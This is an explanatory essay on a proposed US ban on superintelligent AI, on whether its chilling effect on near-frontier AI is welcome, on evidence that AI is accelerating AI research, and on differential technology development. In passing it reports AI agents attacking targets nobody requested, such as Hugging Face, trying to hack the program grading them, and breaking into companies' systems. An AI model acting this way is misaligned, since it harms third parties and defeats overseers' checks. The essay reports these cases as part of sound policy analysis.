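# Slowing general AI progress as a welcome side effect of a superintelligence ban

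## What a superintelligence ban would forbid and what else it could slow

A superintelligence ban is a law against building AI far more capable than humans. Campaigners petitioned for one in October 2025, and by September 2026 legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills for one, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Such a law could also slow work on less capable AI. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also make today's chatbots, coding agents and research assistants, and they would probably get there by improving those products. A developer who cannot tell how much improvement the law allows has a reason to stop early. Critics of a ban count the lost progress as a harm, since AI just below the legal limit might bring new medicines and economic growth. Some supporters answer that the wider slowdown is itself good.

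Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In an early definition from 1997, quoted on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nobody has built one. An example would be a single system that far outperformed the best virologists at virology, the best chip designers at chip design, and the best experts in nearly every other field.

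Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Astra was an example when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that equals human reasoning. Near-frontier AI is the wider group of general-purpose systems at or close to the frontier but short of superintelligence. It includes Astra and, for example, a flagship model that its developer replaced a few months ago. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading mammograms or predicting the structure of proteins.

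A ban's spillover is its effect on work it was not meant to forbid. Part of it comes from what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work for fear that a court might find it unlawful. The likely amount of spillover depends a good deal on how the ban is worded.

### The Statement and the Act

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, organised the petition of October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to the institute's press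 release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. He reads it as only asking developers to show adequate safety measures first. The Statement has no legal force, so no laboratory has to determine whether it would prohibit a given model.

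The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) would impose a permanent prohibition, with no conditions for lifting it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and points out that only another act of Congress could undo it.

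The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If Brockman was right about Astra, a product released that same day came close to meeting this test. The bill as introduced sets a higher bar. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is still easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system could pass it by a small margin and in most fields instead of nearly all. Much would also depend on whether systems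 are compared with an average adult or with the best specialist, and Marcus calls the proposal naive about how hard such things are to benchmark.

A second prohibition reaches further down. The bill also outlaws any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six of them. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and identifies hacking into computers as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three:

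- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also gives the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability. A single such ability would put a system under the ban, which would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even inside the company that made it.

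The pause would immediately stop work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Stan reports that work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and that any company building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release. The sponsors intend and announce this slowdown, so it isn't strictly spillover, but it would hold up the same medical and scientific work. The threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, so the pause would cover large models whatever their purpose.

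Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, meaning that a court could order the business to dissolve (Ganglani, 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway.

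The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as facing "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Parts of it may last longer. In November Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems, should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how that would work, Casar pointed to the existing Act. The wording of the Act's first precursor trait therefore matters even if the rest fails to pass.

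### One laboratory's decision

Suppose a company trains a general model and gives it to its chemists. The model makes their work much faster by reading the literature on a disease, proposing molecules, writing the software that screens them and planning the next round of tests. The company's software engineers then find that the same model also speeds up their work by reading papers on training methods, proposing changes, writing the code and running the experiments.

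Much of drug research and much of AI research consist of programming, statistics and experimental design, so a general model that is good at these things will help both the chemists and the engineers. Sanders and Casar have a reason to worry about the engineers' use of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* gives the standard account, in which a company whose model outperforms its best researchers at improving AI has a tremendous incentive to hand the research over to the model, and each improved model might then build the next. The chemists' use raises no such worry, but the first precursor trait is a matter of the model's capacity, which would remain even if the company forbade its engineers to use the model.

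So the company's lawyers have to decide what "greatly accelerate" means. Saving a tenth of the engineers' time presumably doesn't qualify, but doubling their output might. There is no set threshold between the two, and the department that could set one would first have to hire its staff. Suppose the lawyers estimate a one in twenty chance that a court would rule against the company. That is a good legal position in an ordinary commercial case, where the worst outcome is a fine, but a much worse one when the worst outcome is dissolution and prison. The recklessness standard increases the risk further, because a memo describing the risk is evidence that the executives knew about it.

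The company could train a weaker general model, build a narrow chemistry system instead, or drop the project. It could also try to remove the model's skill at AI research, though this may weaken its skill at chemistry software. Any of these choices is a chilling effect if the original model was lawful, but if it was unlawful, the prohibition itself causes the loss of the drug research. The effect on patients would be much the same in either case. The bill also forbids funding or possessing such a system, so an investor faces the same question, as does a university that keeps a copy on its own computers.

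### Whether the Act would reach AI already in use

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November 2026 that this uncertainty is partly imaginary, because the Act plainly covers today's leading systems. He notes that the bill's sponsors said in their September press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, and one is enough for a ban. Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks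 that "automate" needs no such adverb.

The wording of the bill supports most of this. A system that displays one trait is illegal, whether or not it has done any harm. The argument is weaker on "automate". The trait concerns automating "the process" of AI research and development, and a court could take that to mean the whole process, from choosing the questions to judging the results. A model that writes the code while people direct the work has automated only some steps. A press release does not settle the point, since judges start from the statute. But the other half of the phrase, on greatly accelerating research, covers much of what this reading would exclude. A model can greatly accelerate research while people still run it, and a doubled rate of improvement, due mostly to AI, is a very clear example.

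Hacking is a stronger example. According to the sponsors' announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged instances of their AI breaking into other companies' systems, so it would be hard to argue that those models lacked the capacity to do so.

Some evidence suggests that Sanders and Casar want something milder. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and praised "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reports. In their summary, the new department supervises the *removal* of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could make a model comply and keep it. The charter system also presupposes that some advanced AI remains legal, which would be odd if the ban already covered nearly every model large enough to need a charter. A court might read the six traits narrowly for that reason, but a company deciding what to train next year can't count on it. Schlangen's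 conclusion therefore holds for the strongest models at the leading laboratories, but much less clearly for the weaker general models in everyday use, unless courts interpret a trait like deceiving humans as broadly as possible.

### Three answers to the complaint

Supporters of a ban have three replies to the objection that it would hold back useful AI. They often combine these replies in speeches, although the three are hard to reconcile.

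One reply is that the spillover will be small, because useful tools stay legal. Hardin writes that the Statement's backers want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed similar language, which Marcus quotes with approval. It would allow narrow tools, as well as systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber abilities and autonomy. Developers would have to show an independent authority that anything more capable is safe. This would fully protect a model that reads mammograms. It would do little for the company with the chemistry project, whose model is useful to the chemists because it is general and close to the frontier. The reply depends on the assumption that most of the benefits come from narrow or older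 systems.

Another view is that the spillover is real and regrettable but worth accepting. In a statement that Cappelletti quotes, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Act, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not be "playing such games" with it. He thus grants that a ban may deprive the world of something very good. He was speaking only of superintelligence, but anyone willing to give that up to avoid a catastrophe would presumably give up some near-frontier AI as well.

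The last reply is that the slowdown is welcome. Sanders comes close to saying this. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told Cappelletti, and his office wrote in its announcement of pausing "increasingly powerful AI" in general. But he was defending a deliberate pause, while this reply also welcomes any slowing the law causes by accident.

The three views would lead to different reactions if someone found a perfectly clear legal test for superintelligence, one that left developers below the line with nothing to fear. Someone who thinks the spillover is small would care little about the test, while someone who regrets the spillover would adopt it at once. Someone who welcomes the spillover would lose a benefit of the ban and would want another way to slow near-frontier AI, perhaps an explicit limit on its pace.

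Spelled out, the case for welcoming the slowdown has three premises:

1. Slower growth in the capabilities of general AI lowers the risk of catastrophe.
2. The same slowdown holds back protective work, such as safety research, defences and the building of institutions, less than it holds back capabilities.
3. The benefits lost through the slowdown are smaller than the risk avoided.

Premise 1 concerns AI progress worldwide, but the Act would bind people in the United States. If laboratories elsewhere continued at full speed, American caution would slow the frontier less than it slowed American companies. Marcus thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee that the country falls behind. For this reason, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements, a task Sanders compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar acknowledged that some people inside and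 outside the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

The argument depends on Premise 2 more than it seems to. If a frightened industry did half as much of everything, including safety research, the world would reach the same dangerous systems later but no better prepared, though the delay would still be worth something to the people who lived through it. Premise 3 requires comparing a lost cure with a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree about how to do that. Someone who rejects Premise 3 can still support a ban on superintelligence, but has to regard the spillover as a drawback and try to keep it small.

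## Why some supporters of a ban welcome slower AI progress

Deliberately slowing AI is a fairly new idea, even among people who think AI could kill everyone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained that people worried about extinction had dismissed the idea almost without discussion. By her account, they were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that political obstacles deserved as much ambition as technical ones.

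Her essay lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, such as human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. Another is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. This is good evidence that a government can hold back something valuable for decades. It is also an example of what critics of a superintelligence ban fear, because a vaccine might have prevented some of those deaths.

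Grace also discussed objections she had heard, including that campaigning for a slowdown would offend friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill was useful to safety researchers. That objection is weaker now that the heads of some of the largest AI companies have joined the call for a slowdown, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (September 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already urged an industry-wide pause in June, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers had to slow down. He also insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and this worry about losing a race is as common now as it was in 2022.

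Supporters of a ban have four main reasons to welcome slower progress in general AI, although some of the clearest statements of these reasons come from opponents of a ban such as Amodei.

### The unknown distance to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to the book, they say nobody knows how many more breakthroughs it will take before AI systems can do AI research and build smarter systems. It could take one or five. If nobody can tell in advance which breakthrough will give AI systems this ability, any general advance may be the last safe one. A law that discourages all general advances, even lawful ones, reduces how often developers risk making that breakthrough.

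A slowdown postpones the danger, but it lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to find out where the line is or how to cross it safely. Suppose the breakthrough that crosses the line is equally likely to be any of the next five (Yudkowsky and Soares give no odds). At one breakthrough a year, the chance of crossing the line within two years is 40%. At half that speed it is 20%, but the total risk from all five breakthroughs is the same, spread over ten years instead of five.

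In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström concludes that slowing AI development isn't enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. A driver who can't see the edge should stop the car, because slowing to 50 km/h only delays the fall.

The argument assumes that progress comes in separate leaps, with no warning before the fatal one, which is doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, describes most progress as incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If so, AI's ability to do AI research should rise gradually, and people can measure it as it rises.

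Evaluators can't yet measure very well how far AI models can automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR couldn't say for certain, even though it had seen a private version of the risk report and a great deal of internal data.

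### Cheaper training and the case for a research ban

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments need something inspectors can find. At present that is hardware, because training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that better algorithms will make hardware a less reliable sign. They point to a single 2017 paper, which introduced the Transformer and made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. If a later discovery made powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, governments would have to monitor far more people, using more onerous measures that would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to control the chips and also outlaw research into more powerful and efficient algorithms.

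Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they estimate that making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also have much less money. Yudkowsky and Soares give no data for the 99.9% figure. If 100,000 people were capable of such work, 100 would remain undeterred. Police might be able to handle that many people, but each could have AI models doing much of the work, so counting people may badly understate how much research would continue.

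For some supporters, the purpose of the law is to deter research. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a writer on AI risk, asked for policies that would slow research even if people could physically evade them. (By AGI he meant systems more capable in general than humanity, which is close to what others call superintelligence.) His examples included making it illegal to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. He expected such laws to work largely by making the research less respectable, since researchers like to publish and want their society's approval. He also thought that if the FBI felt it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, that might discourage research, even if agents had to find some loosely related crime to charge.

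Benson-Tilsen wrote in capital letters that he was not asking how to slow AI-related activity in general. He hoped a clear ban would let other AI researchers build a niche of their own and feel less need to oppose regulation. But he also wanted the ban's definition to be broad enough to cover a "generalist scientist tool-AI". A drug company whose general model helps both its chemists and its software engineers has built something of this sort. Benson-Tilsen would deliberately discourage that project, though he hoped to spare most of the field.

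Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to lose some AI progress, but they also want to limit the loss. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another supplement to their book, they would let people keep today's chatbots and would exempt medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids dangerous generality. They admit that the world would miss out on developments that come as AI gets smarter but is not yet smart enough to kill everyone, and reply that most people aren't clamouring for those. They don't favour slowing technology for its own sake, and they think American rules hold back new drugs, housing and nuclear power far too much.

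Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has supplied some of the best evidence for the premise about algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he says that better algorithms have raised capabilities more than extra computing power has in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

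Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates how much AI progress comes from better software by comparing models' capabilities with their training compute. If outsiders' overestimates of compute have grown over the years, such calculations have overstated compute's contribution to progress and understated that of algorithms.

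Better algorithms also weaken legal limits based on compute. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10^25 operations. If, for illustration, efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years.

A training run of 10^26 operations would still be far beyond a hobbyist, though. A top consumer graphics card performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year, so the run would keep about 30,000 cards busy for a year. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take more than six years to bring that down to 30 cards. It could take longer, because many improvements only pay off in very large training runs. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*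 (2026). A design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Discoveries like that help the owner of a data centre much more than a hobbyist.

Kaplan's findings support the claim that algorithms matter a great deal, but they don't show that dangerous training will soon fit on home computers. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because inspectors would have a harder job once a dangerous training run could fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and that could happen much earlier.

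### Time for alignment and for lawmaking

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for scientific consensus and public support, which both take time to build, and slower AI progress would provide some of that time. The fullest recent case for slowing down is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He is mainly concerned with alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. His chief example of misalignment is the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

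He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The delay would also give the public time to decide how to use the technology.

Amodei does not think delay is always useful. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he says, nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

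This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend awkwardly on timing. If stronger models are better subjects for research, a slowdown also delays the models researchers would learn most from. Grace had heard a similar objection in 2022, that people do their best safety work just before the dangerous system arrives. Amodei would have to reply that researchers already have more to study than they can get through, which is probably right for now.

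A bigger difficulty is that extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer. Amodei pairs his slowdown with a plan for outside evaluators to work inside each company and check how it trains its models. A slowdown caused by fear of prosecution would come with no such plan. It might delay a new model by a year without adding any safety researchers or new laws. Supporters of differential technology development would want protective technologies sped up as well as dangerous ones delayed.

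### AI that speeds up AI research

General models also help their makers build the next ones, which is how recursive self-improvement could begin. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On this view, any gain in general capability also speeds up later gains, whatever the developer wanted it for.

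METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The overall estimate is rough, and the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

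The cause of the acceleration matters as much as the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

These numbers are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides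 its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been valuable evidence on whether safety work keeps pace.

OpenAI's data are similarly hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But Radar Digital reports that progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

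Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, has estimated how much faster the research itself must be going. Her calculation, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), goes roughly like this:

1. The growth of capabilities is the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If each used to contribute one unit a year, the total was two. To reach four with no change in compute, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple.
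2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute for experiments unchanged, tripling progress takes nine times the labour.
3. The easy discoveries go first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still.

Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour after allowing for uncertainty in the first step, and she raises this to about ten because of the third step. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. However, the result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If capabilities are growing at only 1.4 times the old rate, the same calculation implies that algorithmic progress is 1.8 times as fast, which would take a little over three times the labour.

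Neither figure shows whether progress will keep accelerating. Davidson says this depends on a ratio, *r*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below one, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI can speed up the search, and progress slows down. Companies may have overestimated *r* because they measured past gains while their training compute was also growing, and the supply of chips could not grow nearly as fast as the software during such an acceleration. Davidson guesses that the correction is small and asks the companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

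The step from faster research to research that needs no people remains the least certain. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job, but AI is getting better at parts of it. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This shows improvement, but not that AI has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

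Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but concedes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. On the available evidence, AI is already speeding up AI research significantly at one leading company, and nobody outside the company can say with much confidence how far the acceleration will go.

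### How much each reason would slow

The worry about self-improvement concerns one use of a model, which is AI research. A rule could let the drug company's chemists go on using their model while keeping the strongest models out of AI research, or limiting how quickly companies could put them to work on it. Amodei proposes speed limits of this kind, and Anthropic has started with a very small one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Häggström finds the offer ridiculous. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, and the waiting would add up to twelve weeks over that period.

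A longer wait would still not affect the chemists, but the Act's first precursor trait would, because it depends only on capacity. The best argument for the broader rule is that conditions on use are hard to enforce. A government may be unable to tell what a company does with a model on its own computers, and anyone who steals a model won't respect the conditions. This argument would be much weaker if inspectors could do what METR did at Anthropic, with fewer redactions.

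The fear of cheap training is a reason to restrict research on training methods, but not to stop a hospital or a drug company from using a general model that already exists. A cap on the largest training runs would not be enough to address this fear, because it would give developers more reason to look for efficient algorithms. They can also improve a model after pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. He would rather base limits on what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work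 of building new models they do.

The unknown distance to superintelligence and the need for more time justify a wider slowdown. Both reasons concern the general capability of the most advanced systems, so they apply to a record-breaking model even if its developer only wants it for chemistry. They apply much less to a model well behind the frontier, which brings nobody closer to superintelligence and gives safety researchers and legislators little new to deal with. Under any of the four arguments, a start-up that abandons such a model because its lawyers are worried gives up something useful for almost no gain in safety.

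## Differential technology development and the test it sets

Supporters who welcome slower AI progress assume that if more capable AI arrives later, protection against it will be further along by then. Nick Bostrom named this kind of policy "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Many later writers shorten the name to "differential technology development".

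Bostrom doubted bans because he thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology that could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrived and sometimes in what order. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many countries had the weapons, and vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons.

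In the same passage, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought that humanity would have to face the danger eventually and that a superintelligence could meanwhile help with other threats, for example by speeding up defences against nanobots. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, reprints the passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) and objects that a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle. In 2002 more people were worrying publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders how much such fashions determine what people regard as protective.

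In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI, recommending that safety work outpace capability work. Brian Tomasik quotes the passage in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that even if someone will eventually invent every feasible technology, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context.

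### Safety, defence and substitutes

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, as smallpox shows. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a 2024 book chapter, sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they learned to cross oceans. If the same two technologies had arrived in the opposite order, vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

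Sandberg also helped write the most systematic account of the principle. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose looking at technologies as a portfolio and asking which ones raise a particular risk and which ones lower it. It may then make sense to delay or halt the first group and advance the second, which has three kinds:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Alignment research is the main example in AI.
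- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do. Encryption that quantum computers cannot break is one, and engineers are trying to install it before such computers become powerful enough to read everyone's secrets.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does for coal. A narrow chemistry system could be a substitute for a general model if it served the chemists as well.

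A safety technology can fail if it comes late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that required a code. Many in the military resented the locks, and Sandberg reports that someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. He compares this to a common complaint among security engineers that people add security at the end instead of designing it in from the start.

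The team presents the principle as "one lens" for finding options, not as a complete policy, and governments would then have to judge those options more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), takes its title from the team's new name for the idea.

### Why the principle does not favour slowing everything

If every technology slowed by the same amount, they would still arrive in the same order. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about a uniform speedup in an essay excerpted in *Differential technological development*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum. If magic replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people would have a better nineteenth century, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. A uniform slowdown would make them happen later.

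Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the principle of differential technology development but rejects a general slowdown. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants people to build technologies, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software, that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He worries about the harm of delaying technology by even a decade, and thinks that slowing a single sector is risky because sectors depend on one another. But he makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that might replace humans as the dominant species.

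The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that if general AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there was no time to rely only on building beneficial technology, and governments also had to slow down harmful technology. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin replied that he would begin with legal liability for people who use AI, and perhaps also for those who develop it, offer it as a service or own the equipment that an AI hacks. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could require fresh signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running.

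Buterin thinks one year of such a pause, spent in "wartime mode", could easily achieve as much as a hundred complacent years. This depends on how people would behave in an emergency, and he gives no evidence for the figure. His plan would also begin the pause only if warning signs appeared, so developers would lose little before then. A vague ban would discourage them as soon as it passed, possibly without putting anyone in wartime mode.

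### The ratio test

Tomasik comes close to stating the test that a slowdown must pass to be welcome. He grants that a richer world is probably wiser. But if AI arrives once the economy reaches a certain size, the question is whether each percentage point of growth brings more wisdom when growth is fast or when it is slow. The same question applies to AI progress, with capabilities in place of growth and safety in place of wisdom.

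Suppose superintelligence is *K* units of capability work away and developers do *c* units a year. It arrives after *K*/*c* years. If safety progress runs at *s* units a year, the world will have *sK*/*c* units of safety when superintelligence arrives. Now suppose a ban multiplies the rate of capability work by *a* and the rate of safety progress by *b*. Superintelligence then takes *K*/(*ac*) years, and safety on arrival is:

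(*b*/*a*) × (*sK*/*c*)

The ban improves on the original figure only if *b* is greater than *a*, that is, if it slows safety progress by a smaller proportion than capabilities progress.

For example, suppose *K* is 6 and *c* and *s* are both 1, so that one unit is the amount of work people now do in a year.

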